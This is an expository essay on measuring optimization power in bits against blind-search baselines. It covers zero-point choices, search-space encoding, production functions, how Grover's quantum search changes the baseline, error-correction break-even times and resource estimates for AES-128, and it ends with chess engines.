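The largest improvements came from two further techniques. One abandons any arrangement that leaves a gap of one or two cells, since every piece has at least three. The other stores landmarks, which are partial arrangements that lead to many solutions, so that the program can jump to them. Finding the landmarks takes a thorough search beforehand, and storing more of them lengthens this preparation but shortens the later search. The preparation counts in full toward the work of solving the puzzle once, but someone who solves it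 a thousand times can spread it over all the attempts.

Comparing only the lengths of searches also ignores failed searches. *Learning to Trace Seiberg Dualities* (2026) tests programs that look for a chain of steps connecting two equivalent theories in physics, and multiplies each program's efficiency by its success rate. A program that searches ten times as efficiently as the baseline but solves half the problems scores five. The paper measures efficiency against two baselines, an uninformed search that works outwards step by step and a search that already uses knowledge of the physics.

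## The view that no single zero point will do

The Soma Cube has at least two plausible zero points, a program that places pieces at random and a blind searcher that ignores collisions, and they differ by 12.7 bits. Some critics conclude that blind search cannot supply one zero point for every problem. They argue that a solver's score above the baseline depends on how rare the answers are and on the choice of blind search at least as much as on skill.

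### Easy problems with rare answers

Subtracting the baseline doesn't answer the objection to optimization power from the reader who gave Yudkowsky the two tasks of ten million bits. A one-line program makes all the bits equal on its first attempt, so the baseline to subtract is log₂ 1, which is zero, and the program's score stays at 9,999,999 bits.

A much clumsier searcher scores almost as well. Suppose a tester reports how many neighbouring pairs of bits differ. The searcher starts with any string and works from left to right, each time flipping every bit from that point onwards. Each flip affects only one pair, so the searcher keeps it if the count falls and undoes it if the count rises. After at most ten million tests, all the bits are equal. The baseline for ten million tests is 23.3 bits, so this searcher scores about 9,999,976 bits above it.

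Nobody knows how many strings qualify as a pleasant song in the other task, but suppose a million of the MP3 file's bits could change freely without spoiling the music. Then at least 2^1,000,000 strings qualify, and producing a song scores at most nine million bits. A composer who succeeds on the first try scores about a million bits less than the one-line program.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, the reader also mentioned a large travelling salesman problem with only two acceptable answers, each a string of bits. If the strings are ten million bits long, solving it is worth exactly as much as making all the bits equal.

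The commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* who compared subtraction with Boolean satisfiability (making a logical formula true) had a similar complaint. Suppose the answer to each problem is a string of 30 binary digits and only one string works. Solving either problem then scores 30 bits above the baseline, even though a calculator does the subtraction at once and a satisfiability program might compute for a week before it submits its one answer. The commenter saw little use in a measure that rates bc, a simple calculator program, as highly as an oracle for all problems in NP, the class of problems whose answers are quick to check.

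A defender can reply that one success on one problem was not meant to measure general ability. The calculator can only guess at satisfiability, so on a test with equal numbers of subtraction and satisfiability problems it would average about 15 bits, against 30 for the oracle. The average does separate them, but the size of the gap depends on the examiner's mix of problems. If nine problems in ten were subtractions, the calculator would average 27.

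### How hard the algorithm is to find

Yudkowsky accepted only random selection as an absolute standard. He preferred to judge how easy a space is by how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches it. On this account, the equal-bits task looks trivial because a program that solves it comes very early in an ordering of all possible programs.

The Python program `print("0"*10**7)` prints ten million zeros and is only 16 characters long. At eight bits per character, someone typing at random would produce it once in 2¹²⁸ attempts, so the target for a blind search through programs is about 128 bits instead of ten million. If the shortest program that writes a pleasant song has 1,000 characters, its target is about 8,000 bits, which makes the song the harder task, as the reader had felt it was.

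Measuring ease by program length makes it depend on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which a one-character program prints the song. Short programs can also be very slow. A few lines of code can try every assignment for a logical formula, so program length alone would make satisfiability look nearly as easy as subtraction. The measure must therefore include running time, which brings back the problem of effort. And a programmer can type those 16 characters in seconds, while a blind search would need about 10³⁸ attempts to find them, so an easy task gets a large score at this level too.

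Scores could also be measured down from the best possible performance, so that a solver loses points for falling short of it instead of gaining them for beating chance. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys research on that limit, the fewest evaluations that any method could need. For a class of problems, the limit is the average number of evaluations the best method needs on the problem in the class that suits it least.

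This works for the one-line program, which would score zero because it matches the ideal of one evaluation. But the ideal for any single problem is one evaluation, because some method tests the right answer first. The song and the travelling salesman problem would therefore count as equally trivial. The ideal is informative only for a class of problems with different answers. For a silent combination lock that could have any combination, the best method is blind search without repeats, so the zero point is the same whether we measure from the top or the bottom.

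### What would have happened anyway

A random draw needs a list of possible outcomes and a weight for each. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows how a bad list can inflate the score. Suppose the preferred outcome is that the laws of physics continue to hold, and the list includes a vast number of outcomes in which they break in different ways. Any object, even a brick, then scores a huge number of bits.

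*Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), a post that builds on Yudkowsky's measure, discusses the more realistic case of a rocket that brings samples back to Earth from another planet. An observer who knows nothing about the rocket could give equal weight to every location in a region of space that contains both planets. An observer who knows how much energy the fuel will release could consider only outcomes that release that much, or only orbits with that energy that pass through the launch site. The more the observer assumes, the less surprising the landing is, and the fewer bits the measure assigns to the same flight. The post acknowledges that there is not always an objective way to measure optimization.

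Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called finding the default distribution "the entire problem". For example, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but to express this in bits, an observer must already know how likely a taco is to turn up in each place. That is close to what the measure was meant to reveal.

One reply was that an experiment can supply the baseline. The experimenter records what happens in an untidy room with a tidying robot, then what happens in the same untidy room without it. If the room becomes tidy by itself in one of 2,048 trials, the robot scores 11 bits.

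This is the best answer to the objection, because it replaces an invented list with a frequency that anyone can check. But estimating such a small chance takes many thousands of trials without the robot. The result also depends on the household. If somebody already tidies the room every other day, the same robot scores one bit.

### Six blind searches for one dial

The choice of reference search matters even if everyone agrees on the list of outcomes. Suppose a safe has a dial with eight settings, numbered 0 to 7 in a circle. The dial starts at 0 and the safe opens at 6. A solver who knows this can open the safe in two steps by turning the dial back two notches. The solver's score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the reference search's average number of steps to the solver's two steps.

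| Reference search | Average steps | Solver's score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting down from 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Random order without repeats | 4 | 1.0 |
| Counting up from 0 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Random jumps to any other setting | 7 | 1.8 |
| Random draws with repeats | 8 | 2.0 |
| Random walk, one notch at a time | 12 | 2.6 |

The random-walk figure comes from a formula in Lovász (1993), *Random Walks on Graphs*. On a ring of n settings, a walker who moves one notch in a random direction at each step takes k(n − k) steps on average to reach a setting k notches away. Here that is 2 × 6 = 12 steps.

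None of the six searches uses any knowledge of where the safe opens, so all of them are blind. Averaging over all the places where the safe might open removes the difference between counting up and counting down. If it is equally likely to open at any setting from 1 to 7, both directions average four steps, the same as random order. But the random walk still averages 12, because it returns to settings it has already tried.

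The gap grows with the number of settings on the dial. With 1,024 settings and a target on the opposite side, random draws take 1,024 steps on average and the random walk takes 262,144, a difference of eight bits. The gap can be larger when the states are arranged less regularly. Lovász quotes a limit by which a random walk among 1,000 states can average about 148 million steps, which would add 17 bits to a solver's score compared with random draws. Chis-Ciure and Levin's K uses a random walk, so it also depends on how the states are arranged.

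Changing the mechanism can also change the score of a solver who makes the same moves. Suppose the dial starts at 0, the safe opens at 1, and a metal stop prevents the dial from passing between 0 and 7. The only possible first move is to 1, so a random walk succeeds in one step and a solver who makes that move scores zero. If someone removes the stop, the random walk may start in the wrong direction and takes seven steps on average, so the solver scores 2.8 bits for the same move. Lovász uses a similar arrangement to show that adding a connection can slow a random walk.

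A single run of the random walk would be an even less reliable reference. In *Hitting Time Distributions of Random Walks on Finite Graphs*, Kumar (2025) simulated 10,000 random walks to the opposite side of a ten-setting ring. The walks took 25 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 20.

### The same settings on three switches

The encoding of the space affects the score too. Suppose the safe has three switches instead of a dial, and each step flips one switch. The switches represent the setting in binary, so all three are off at 0, only the first is on at 4, and all three are on at 7.

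*Finding hitting times in various graphs* (2012) includes a proof that a random walk on d such switches takes an average of 2ᵈ − 1 steps to reach a pattern one flip away, which is seven steps for three switches. Kumar's simulated walks took an average of ten steps to reach the pattern with all three switches flipped.

| Safe opens at | Dial: random walk | Dial: solver | Dial: score (bits) | Switches: random walk | Switches: solver | Switches: score (bits) |
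|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2.0 | 7 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 2.8 | 10 | 3 | 1.7 |

On the dial, reaching 7 looks like a greater achievement than reaching 4, but on the switches it looks like a lesser one. The solver and the random walk have the same moves available in each case, so Chis-Ciure and Levin's rule for a fair comparison doesn't prevent the reversal.

Some search spaces have no natural boundary. Suppose a keypad accepts codes of any length and the right code is 7294. A thief who tries every one-digit code, then every two-digit code, and so on, reaches it on try 8,405. If an examiner counts only the 11,110 codes of up to four digits, success is worth 13.4 bits and the thief finishes 0.4 bits above the baseline. If the examiner counts codes of up to twelve digits, success is worth 40 bits and the same thief finishes 27 bits above it. If there is no limit on length,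 the examiner cannot give every code equal weight.

A defender could fairly say that this thief was betting that people choose short codes, and that the 27 bits measure how well the bet worked. But anyone who searches an endless list has to try some candidates before others, so every such search includes a bet, and the examiner has to choose one of those bets as the zero point.

### What counts as one step

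Even the number of evaluations can mislead, because a solver may do most of its work between them. Suppose a solver must find the largest group among 100 people in which everybody knows everybody else. Each evaluation tests whether all the members of one group know one another. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups, so if only one is the largest, finding it counts as 100 bits.

Doerr describes a method that needs at most 4,951 tests. The solver first tests all 4,950 pairs, which reveals who knows whom. It then works out the largest group from those results alone and submits it. The baseline for 4,951 tests is 12.3 bits, so the solver finishes 87.7 bits above it.

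Nobody knows a method that finds the answer quickly in every case, and the solver could find it by going through all 2¹⁰⁰ groups in its memory. If each group it considers counts as a step, its score falls from 87.7 bits to zero. Doerr deliberately does not count computation between tests. Earlier researchers had suggested limiting this computation, but Doerr thought that would mix different measures of complexity.

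Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) also count tests in *COCO*, their paper on a platform for comparing optimization programs. They point out that processor time depends on the programming language, the coding style and the machine. They write that users can usually convert the results afterwards if a program's own computations take up most of the time in practice.

Counting tests makes sense when each test is expensive, as when an engineer crashes a car, but less sense when each takes little computation, as when a chess program examines a position.

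### Hanson's production function

Robin Hanson proposed using a production function instead of dividing by resources. Economists use production functions to describe how output depends on inputs, such as how a farm's harvest depends on its land, labour and fertilizer. For a mind, the function would give the output on a particular task for every combination of inputs and features. One could then calculate how much the output rises when one input increases and the others stay the same.

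If M machines share a blind search, each making R tests a minute for T minutes, they reach about log₂(M × R × T) bits. Doubling any of the three adds one bit, and ten machines running for one minute reach as many bits as one machine running for ten.

This interchangeability disappears when a searcher learns from earlier tests. If the five-wheel lock shows whether the right number is higher or lower than the one tried, a thief who makes one try at a time needs at most 17. A thief who must make every try at the same moment, on separate copies of the lock, needs 100,000 to be sure of opening one. With two rounds, about 316 tries in each are enough, because the first round narrows the range to about 315 combinations. Doerr notes that a problem can take many more evaluations in parallel than in sequence. Counting only tests therefore omits an important quantity, the number of rounds.

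A production function would describe performance at every budget, so it would answer the objection that nobody knows how one mind would perform with another's budget. It also needs no zero point. However, it doesn't provide a single score or show which of the inputs or features is the intelligence.

Yudkowsky doubted that the proposal solved the problem. Measuring the rate at which output rises with an input still means dividing extra output by extra resource, and he asked whether this was much less naive than dividing the totals. He also pointed out that information is hard to add up. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. If someone writes a unique essay by drawing on a thousand unique memories, no memory can substitute for another, and it is unclear how much resource the essay used.

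He considered a principle from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that might provide a common measure. If an AI divides its computing power well, it should gain nothing by moving a little from one task to another. Each unit of computing power then has the same expected benefit on every task, which gives the AI an internal value for computing power. But an outside observer can use that value only by assuming that the AI divides its resources well, which is part of what a measure of intelligence should establish.

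A commenter questioned whether efficiency always matters. On this view, something is a resource only if spending it on one goal makes it unavailable for another. Efficiency would then matter for intermediate goals but not for an agent's ultimate goal, because the agent has no other use for what it spends on that goal.

Yudkowsky fell back on his partial ordering, which doesn't need a common unit for different resources but leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose three programs each reach 30 bits. The first takes 10 minutes and one gigabyte of memory, the second takes 20 minutes and two gigabytes, and the third takes five minutes and four gigabytes. The first ranks above the second because it uses less time and less memory. The third is faster than both but needs more memory, so the ordering doesn't rank it against either.

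As the list of resources grows, it becomes more common that neither of two programs uses less of every resource. Suppose two programs achieve the same result, and each is equally likely to use less of any given resource, independently of the other resources. With two resources, one program uses less of both half the time. With ten, one program uses less of all ten in an average of one out of 512 comparisons.

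### Two solvers on the same problem

Much of the disagreement disappears when two solvers reach the same outcome on the same problem. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the numbers of evaluations they use, and let Q_ref be the average number that a reference search needs. The difference between their scores is

log₂(Q_ref/Q₁) − log₂(Q_ref/Q₂) = log₂(Q₂/Q₁)

The reference search cancels when one solver's score is subtracted from another's. On the eight-setting dial, a solver who reaches 6 by turning forward six notches scores log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, lower than one who turns back two notches. The gap is the same for all six reference searches in the table, although each solver's own score varies by 2.6 bits depending on which search is used.

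The rarity of the target also cancels. In the equal-bits task, the one-line program and the searcher who runs ten million tests both have absurdly large scores, but their scores differ by only 23.3 bits, which reasonably describes how much better the one-line program is.

Hansen and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for optimization programs. If the target is fixed, one program may be seven times as fast as another. If the budget is fixed, one program may get twice as close to the ideal value, but this has no general meaning, because how much harder it is to get twice as close depends on the problem. Counting in bits would give it a meaning, but only by measuring against blind search.

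A fair comparison has to include failed attempts. Hansen and colleagues imagine restarting a program until it succeeds and counting the tests from every attempt. Suppose one program always succeeds in 100 tests, while another stops after 20 tests and succeeds a quarter of the time. The second needs four attempts on average, or 80 tests, so its lead is log₂(100/80) = 0.3 bits. Counting only its successful attempts, at 20 tests each, would give a lead of 2.3 bits.

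The effort of both solvers must also be measured in the same unit. If one makes 1,000 evaluations that take ten seconds each and the other makes a million that take a millisecond each, the first leads by ten bits in evaluations but trails by 3.3 bits in time. Choosing between these figures requires deciding which resource matters, but it still doesn't require a zero point.

When the outcomes differ, the cancellation is incomplete. If the solvers achieve b₁ and b₂ bits, the difference between their scores above the blind baseline is

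(b₁ − b₂) + log₂(Q₂/Q₁)

The first term depends on how much weight the measure gives to the outcomes between the two results. If the first solver's result is in the top 0.1% and the second's is in the top 1%, this term is 3.3 bits. If different weights put the second result in the top 10% and leave the first in the top 0.1%, the term doubles to 6.6 bits.

The reference also cancels over a whole test if both solvers reach the same outcomes on every problem, because it drops out of the difference on each problem and therefore out of the average difference. An examiner can then rank the solvers without deciding what a score of zero means on any problem. The ranking still depends on the mix of problems, because each solver may be faster on a different kind.

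Absolute scores need a zero point, and so do comparisons between solvers that worked on different problems. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a commenter imagined giving one agent an easy task and an otherwise identical agent an impossibly hard one. A measure could rate them equally because they are built alike, or rate the first higher because it succeeds. The commenter therefore thought comparisons should be limited to agents with the same goals. Another participant agreed that comparing agents with different goals can be unfair, but thought the agent with the easy task probably has more optimization power.

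## How quantum search changes the baseline

The reference searches compared so far all rest on the physical assumption that each test examines one candidate. A quantum computer can apply a single test to a combination of all the candidates, and a blind search on one gains about two bits, rather than one, each time its effort doubles. The zero point may therefore depend on which machines physics allows as well as on mathematics.

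### Grover's algorithm step by step

The computer scientist Lov Grover described quantum search in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (1996). The algorithm assumes N candidates in no useful order and a test that identifies the right one.

An ordinary computer works on one candidate at a time. A quantum computer can hold a superposition, which gives every candidate a number called its amplitude. Measuring the computer returns a single candidate and destroys the superposition. The chance of getting a particular candidate is the square of its amplitude, so the squares of all the amplitudes add up to one. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel.

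The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every candidate the same amplitude, 1/√N.
2. Apply the test to the whole superposition in a way that reverses the sign of the target's amplitude and leaves the others alone.
3. Reflect every amplitude about the mean, so that one that was a certain distance below the mean ends up the same distance above it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 the right number of times, then measure.

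The sign flip alone achieves nothing, because a number and its negative have the same square. But it puts the target's amplitude far below the mean, and the reflection then carries it far above. On a safe dial with eight settings, one of which opens the safe, the amplitudes change like this:

| Step | Target's amplitude | Every other amplitude | Chance of measuring the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal superposition | 0.354 | 0.354 | 12.5% |
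| First sign flip | −0.354 | 0.354 | 12.5% |
| Reflection about the mean, 0.265 | 0.884 | 0.177 | 78.1% |
| Second sign flip | −0.884 | 0.177 | 78.1% |
| Reflection about the mean, 0.044 | 0.972 | −0.088 | 94.5% |

With two tests, quantum search has a 94.5% chance of finding the right setting, compared with 25% for an ordinary blind search. A third test would reduce quantum search's chance to 33%.

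### Why the chance of success rises and falls

All the wrong candidates keep the same amplitude as each other, so two numbers describe the whole state. We can draw it as an arrow of length one, with the targets pointing straight up and the wrong candidates pointing sideways. The arrow starts at a small angle θ above the horizontal, and each iteration turns it upwards by 2θ. If K of the N candidates are targets, then after k iterations

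chance of success = sin²((2k + 1)θ), where sin θ = √(K/N)

Boyer, Brassard and colleagues derived this formula in *Tight bounds on quantum searching* (1996). The arrow points almost straight up after about (π/4)√(N/K) iterations, and further iterations tip it past vertical.

With 2²⁰ candidates (1,048,576) and one target, the search needs 804 iterations. An ordinary search without repeats needs 524,288 tries on average.

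| Iterations or tries | Quantum chance of success | Gain over the previous row (bits) | Ordinary blind search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.97% | – | 0.005% |
| 100 | 3.8% | 1.97 | 0.010% |
| 200 | 14.6% | 1.94 | 0.019% |
| 400 | 49.7% | 1.77 | 0.038% |
| 804 | almost 100% | 1.01 | 0.077% |
| 1,608 | almost 0% | – | 0.153% |

The gain is close to two bits in the early rows because each iteration adds about the same amount to the target's amplitude. Doubling the iterations doubles the amplitude and so quadruples the chance of success, which is the amplitude squared. In an ordinary search, doubling the tries only doubles the chance.

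The last iterations before 804 add little to the chance of success, so stopping early takes fewer iterations on average, even though the search sometimes fails and has to restart. Boyer and colleagues calculate that a search stopped after 596 iterations succeeds 84% of the time, and that repeating it until it succeeds takes 706 iterations on average.

Quantum search can overshoot, unlike ordinary blind search. If the same space contained four targets instead of one, 804 iterations would find one of them less than once in a million attempts. A searcher who doesn't know the number of targets can choose the number of iterations at random from a range that grows after each failure. Boyer and colleagues prove that this takes at most about (9/4)√(N/K) iterations on average when targets are rare, which is only a constant factor more than if the number were known.

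### The ceiling of two bits per doubling

Testing every candidate at once does not by itself make a search fast. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) considers a machine that tests all 2ⁿ candidates in superposition and immediately measures the result. It succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, the same as one random guess. Grover's algorithm does better by building up the target's amplitude over many tests. While its chance of success is still small, that chance is about 4k²/2ⁿ after k tests, compared with k/2ⁿ for ordinary blind search.

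Bennett and colleagues also proved that no quantum algorithm can improve on this quadratic gain if it can only test candidates. The proof compares two runs of the same algorithm, one with no target and one with a target in an unknown location. The runs can differ only through tests that touch the target, and each test can increase the distance between their states by at most twice the amplitude on the target's location. The squares of the amplitudes over N locations add up to one, so a typical location has an amplitude of at most about 1/√N. After Q tests, the distance is typically no more than 2Q/√N, and the chance of telling the runs apart grows with the square of that distance, or 4Q²/N.

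Boyer and colleagues showed that Grover's algorithm is within a few percent of optimal for a search with a 50% chance of success. Zalka (1999), in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, then proved that for any number of tests up to about (π/4)√N, no quantum algorithm has a higher chance than Grover's of finding a single target. Apart from small corrections, quantum search without structure can therefore gain at most two bits each time the number of tests doubles.

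The ceiling applies when each test checks one candidate, even if the machine runs the test on a superposition of candidates. Grover showed in *Quantum computers can search arbitrarily large databases by a single query* (1997) that a quantum computer needs only one yes-or-no query if that query can cover many candidates together. An ordinary computer needs about log₂ N such queries, or 20 for a space of 2²⁰ candidates, as with the lock that reports "higher" or "lower".

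### The quantum baseline

The size of target that a quantum search can expect to hit follows from the iteration count. A target of b bits takes (π/4) × 2^(b/2) iterations, so Q iterations are enough for a target of

quantum baseline ≈ 2 log₂ Q + 0.7 bits

| Evaluations | Ordinary baseline (bits) | Quantum baseline (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 10.0 | 20.6 |
| One million | 19.9 | 40.6 |
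| One billion | 29.9 | 60.5 |
| Two trillion | 40.9 | 82.4 |

The mind that achieved 80 bits with two trillion evaluations is 39.1 bits above the ordinary baseline but 2.4 bits below the quantum one. A quantum computer that knew nothing about the problem would have reached the same result with 860 billion evaluations.

With quantum search as the baseline, bits gained no longer equal doublings of effort saved. The mind's 860 billion evaluations were 2.3 times as many as a quantum search would need. The base-2 logarithm of 2.3 is 1.2, half of the 2.4-bit shortfall. The two figures would agree against ordinary blind search, where each doubling of effort adds one bit, but in quantum search each doubling adds two. A score must therefore specify whether it counts bits of outcome or doublings of effort. Chis-Ciure and Levin's K compares effort, so it would change by only half as much as a score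 that compares outcomes.

The margin is so thin that the way look-ups are counted also matters. Boyer and colleagues count two per iteration, one to fetch the test's answer and one to erase it so that the amplitudes can combine. On that count, the quantum baseline drops by two bits and the 80-bit mind falls short of it by only 0.4 bits. Bennett and colleagues describe a way to flip the amplitude's sign with a single query, which supports counting one look-up per iteration. Zalka adds that the quantum version of the test may still take longer to run than the ordinary one because it has to clear its working memory.

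Knowledge of a problem can still beat quantum search by a wide margin. On the silent five-wheel lock, Grover's algorithm needs 248 iterations. The thief who hears each wheel click needs 27.5 tests, which puts him 6.4 bits above the quantum baseline, down from 11.8 above the ordinary one. His lead grows with each extra wheel, which multiplies the number of quantum iterations by 3.2 but adds only a few tests to his search.

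The baseline also applies to problems in which some candidates are better than others. A quantum computer can search for any candidate better than the best so far, then repeat the search each time it finds one. *Quantum-Accelerated Self-Consistent Field* (2026) applies this method, called Grover adaptive search, to a chemistry problem and notes that the method needs on the order of √N operations instead of N.

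### More machines are worth less than more time

Using four times as many machines cuts the running time of an ordinary blind search to a quarter, but it only halves the time of a quantum search. If four quantum computers divide the 2²⁰ candidates equally, the one whose quarter contains the target finds it after 402 iterations, half as many as a single computer would need to search the whole set. Together, the four perform 1,608 iterations, twice as many as the single computer.

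Zalka proved that no cleverer arrangement helps, even if the machines share a superposition: S machines shorten a quantum search by a factor of only √S. If M machines each make T evaluations, the baseline is

log₂ M + 2 log₂ T + 0.7 bits

Doubling the running time adds two bits to the quantum baseline, and doubling the number of machines adds one. The baseline therefore depends on how the evaluations are divided among machines as well as on their total number. Two trillion evaluations in sequence give a baseline of 82.4 bits, but if a million machines make two million each, the baseline is only 62.5 bits. The same 80-bit result would then be 17.5 bits above it.

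AI systems have recently looked for better ways to run quantum searches in parallel. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), by Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, teams of AI agents wrote search programs along with computer-checked proofs of their correctness and cost. The programs only matched the best published methods for finding a single target, but they reduced the number of rounds needed to find any one of several targets by a factor of up to 1.22. Karagiannis (2026), in *Machine-Checked Depth-Constrained Costs for Grover Attacks on AES and SHA-2*, calculates that this factor reduces the effort by 0.29 bits, or by 0.57 bits when a time limit forces the search onto many machines. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm* (2026) took a different approach, finding only the block that contains the target, and did not surpass the established parallel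 schemes.

### Better method or better hardware

Whether the quantum baseline should replace the ordinary one depends partly on what kind of improvement Grover's algorithm is. One could call it a better method. It finds a target among 2²⁰ candidates in 804 evaluations, which the usual formula scores as 10.3 bits above the ordinary baseline. This speedup required someone to discover how to make the amplitudes reinforce each other, as well as quantum hardware. Without that technique, a quantum computer that tests every candidate at once and then measures does no better than a random guess.

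One could also call Grover's algorithm the same blind search on a better machine. Grover wrote that it "does not use any knowledge about the problem", and it performs the same operations wherever the target lies, which fits the definition of blind search. Yet it opens the silent lock in far fewer than 50,000.5 tries, the average that no ordinary method can beat. The gain comes from a kind of test outside the no-free-lunch theorem, which covers only tests that return the value of one definite candidate. It cannot come from a better fit between method and problem, because the lock has no structure to exploit.

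The hardware reading better suits the purpose of subtracting a baseline, which is to stop a score from growing with effort alone. Against the ordinary baseline, a quantum computer with no information about the problem would score 20.6 bits after a million evaluations and gain another bit each time the number of evaluations doubled. Its score stays near zero against the quantum baseline. Grover then gets the credit for inventing the algorithm, much as Deep Blue's programmers get the credit for the work of programming it.

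*Quantum-Accelerated Self-Consistent Field* already describes a Grover speedup as a baseline for judging more sophisticated quantum optimization methods. Alpha–beta pruning, by contrast, can cut the number of positions a chess program searches to about its square root on an ordinary computer, but the bits it saves count toward the program's measured intelligence because it uses the structure of the game.

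By the same reasoning, a mind that runs on ordinary hardware should be compared with ordinary blind search. The 80-bit mind keeps its 39.1 bits if the question is how well its method suits the problem. If the question is whether to use that mind or a quantum computer, the quantum baseline is the right comparison. Mathematics determines the baseline for each kind of machine, but not which machine to compare with.

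### Time, error correction and the break-even point

Counting evaluations favours quantum computers because the count leaves out how slow each of their evaluations is. Quantum hardware makes frequent errors, so designers plan to combine many physical qubits, the basic units of quantum memory, into one error-corrected logical qubit. Some elementary operations on logical qubits are then slow.

In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) estimated that an error-corrected Toffoli gate would take about 170 microseconds, whereas an ordinary processor completes a step in a third of a nanosecond. If a quantum search makes M tests lasting t_Q each and an ordinary search makes M² tests lasting t_C each, the two finish together when M = t_Q/t_C, after a time of t_Q²/t_C. For a very simple test with only 100 Toffoli gates, t_Q is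 17 milliseconds and t_C is 33 nanoseconds, so the quantum computer breaks even after 2.4 hours.

That comparison assumes the ordinary computer has a single processor core. Blind search is easy to divide among many cores, and each added core delays the break-even point.

| Ordinary cores | Break-even time | Size of target at break-even (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 hours | 38 |
| 1,000 | 100 days | 58 |
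| 1,000,000 | 280 years | 78 |

If we measure effort in time, the best available blind search is ordinary search before the break-even point and quantum search after it. The baseline therefore gains one bit per doubling of time until that point, and two bits per doubling from then on.

The break-even point is further away in more realistic tests. For simulated annealing, an optimization method that makes random changes and accepts bad ones less often as it runs, Babbush and colleagues found a break-even time of 320 days against one core and 880 years against a thousandfold parallel speedup. The break-even time falls with the square of the quantum gates' speed, so gates a thousand times as fast would cut the 100 days in the table to 8.8 seconds. Babbush and colleagues thought this would probably need a significant breakthrough.

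In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) compared a single present-day chip with an optimistic projection of a future quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits. The chip was more than 10¹⁰ times as fast at elementary operations. For a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup to overtake the chip within about two weeks, testing each candidate could take at most 68 binary operations, which they judged too few for any non-trivial application.

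### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not overturned that conclusion for blind search. A textbook, *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025), predicts that the faster clock speeds of ordinary computers will cancel Grover's advantage for any search feasible in the near future, though it allows that longer-term progress could change this. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) examines a task that is already brute-force search, in which miners try inputs to a scrambling function until one gives a small enough output. It finds that ordinary computers are still faster and cheaper for this task.

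Experiments with error-corrected search are still very small. *Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2025) reports running Grover's algorithm on three logical qubits, with eight candidates and two targets. When a quarter of the candidates are targets, θ is 30 degrees, so one iteration turns the arrow exactly upright and would find a target every time on a machine without noise.

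A machine without full error correction might keep some of the advantage, but this is less settled. Earlier proofs showed that a constant error rate per test destroys it. *Oracle Distillation* (2026) shows that it can survive if the errors are local and rare enough. The number of tests then grows roughly as N^(1/2 + γ), where γ shrinks towards zero as the noise does. Doubling the effort adds 1/(1/2 + γ) bits, or about 1.7 bits when γ is 0.1, so even the slope of the quantum baseline can depend on the quality of the hardware.

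Estimates of the resources needed for error correction have also both risen and fallen. Magic state cultivation is a newer method that takes fewer resources to prepare the special states used by resource-intensive gates. *The practical cost of magic state cultivation* (2026) points out that existing estimates assume a noiseless check that would destroy the state in practice, and that each usable state takes more resources to prepare without it.

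AES-128, a widely used cipher, has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. The engineer Filippo Valsorda argues in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* (2026) that people often misread Grover's algorithm as halving the security of such keys, from 128 bits to 64. The search does need only about 2⁶⁴ iterations, but each takes many operations, and the iterations have to run one after another. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) lists a circuit that performs one iteration with about 448,000 gates in 2,086 successive layers. Even at an optimistic one microsecond per layer, a single quantum computer would take about 960 million years to complete the search.

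Using more machines shortens the search, but the square-root rule means that a very large number are needed. The US standards agency NIST considers attacks limited to 2⁴⁰, 2⁶⁴ or 2⁹⁶ successive layers of gates. At 30 microseconds per layer, 2⁴⁰ layers take about a year. Karagiannis, using an older and deeper circuit, calculates that the 2⁴⁰ limit would require 3.9 × 10²² quantum computers. The number of machines is proportional to the square of the circuit's depth, so the circuit with 2,086 layers would need about 8 × 10²⁰. With a limit of 2⁶⁴ layers, Karagiannis's figure falls to 140 million machines, but each would run for millions of years.

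Quantum computers threaten other kinds of encryption much sooner than AES-128. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) compares the AES-128 search, which needs 2,953 logical qubits and 2⁶⁴ iterations, with a March 2026 estimate for breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve keys. The elliptic-curve attack would need at most 1,200 logical qubits and take minutes. It uses Shor's algorithm, which exploits the mathematical structure of elliptic curves instead of searching through the keys.

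## Chess engines and positions searched per second

Chess programs, known as engines, look ahead through possible moves and replies, evaluate the resulting positions, and choose the move with the best result they can force. They also count the positions they search, which gives a measure of effort to compare with their results. In the best-known comparison, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the champion engine Stockfish while searching about a thousandth as many positions. If each position counts as one evaluation, AlphaZero saved ten bits on every move. That figure is correct as a count of positions, but it doesn't measure how far either engine is above blind search, and AlphaZero's lead shrinks or reverses under most other measures of effort.

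### Deep Blue and the charge of blindness

In 1997, long before AlphaZero, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second. Many commentators insisted that Deep Blue showed no intelligence, because it went through millions of move sequences "blindly", without understanding them.

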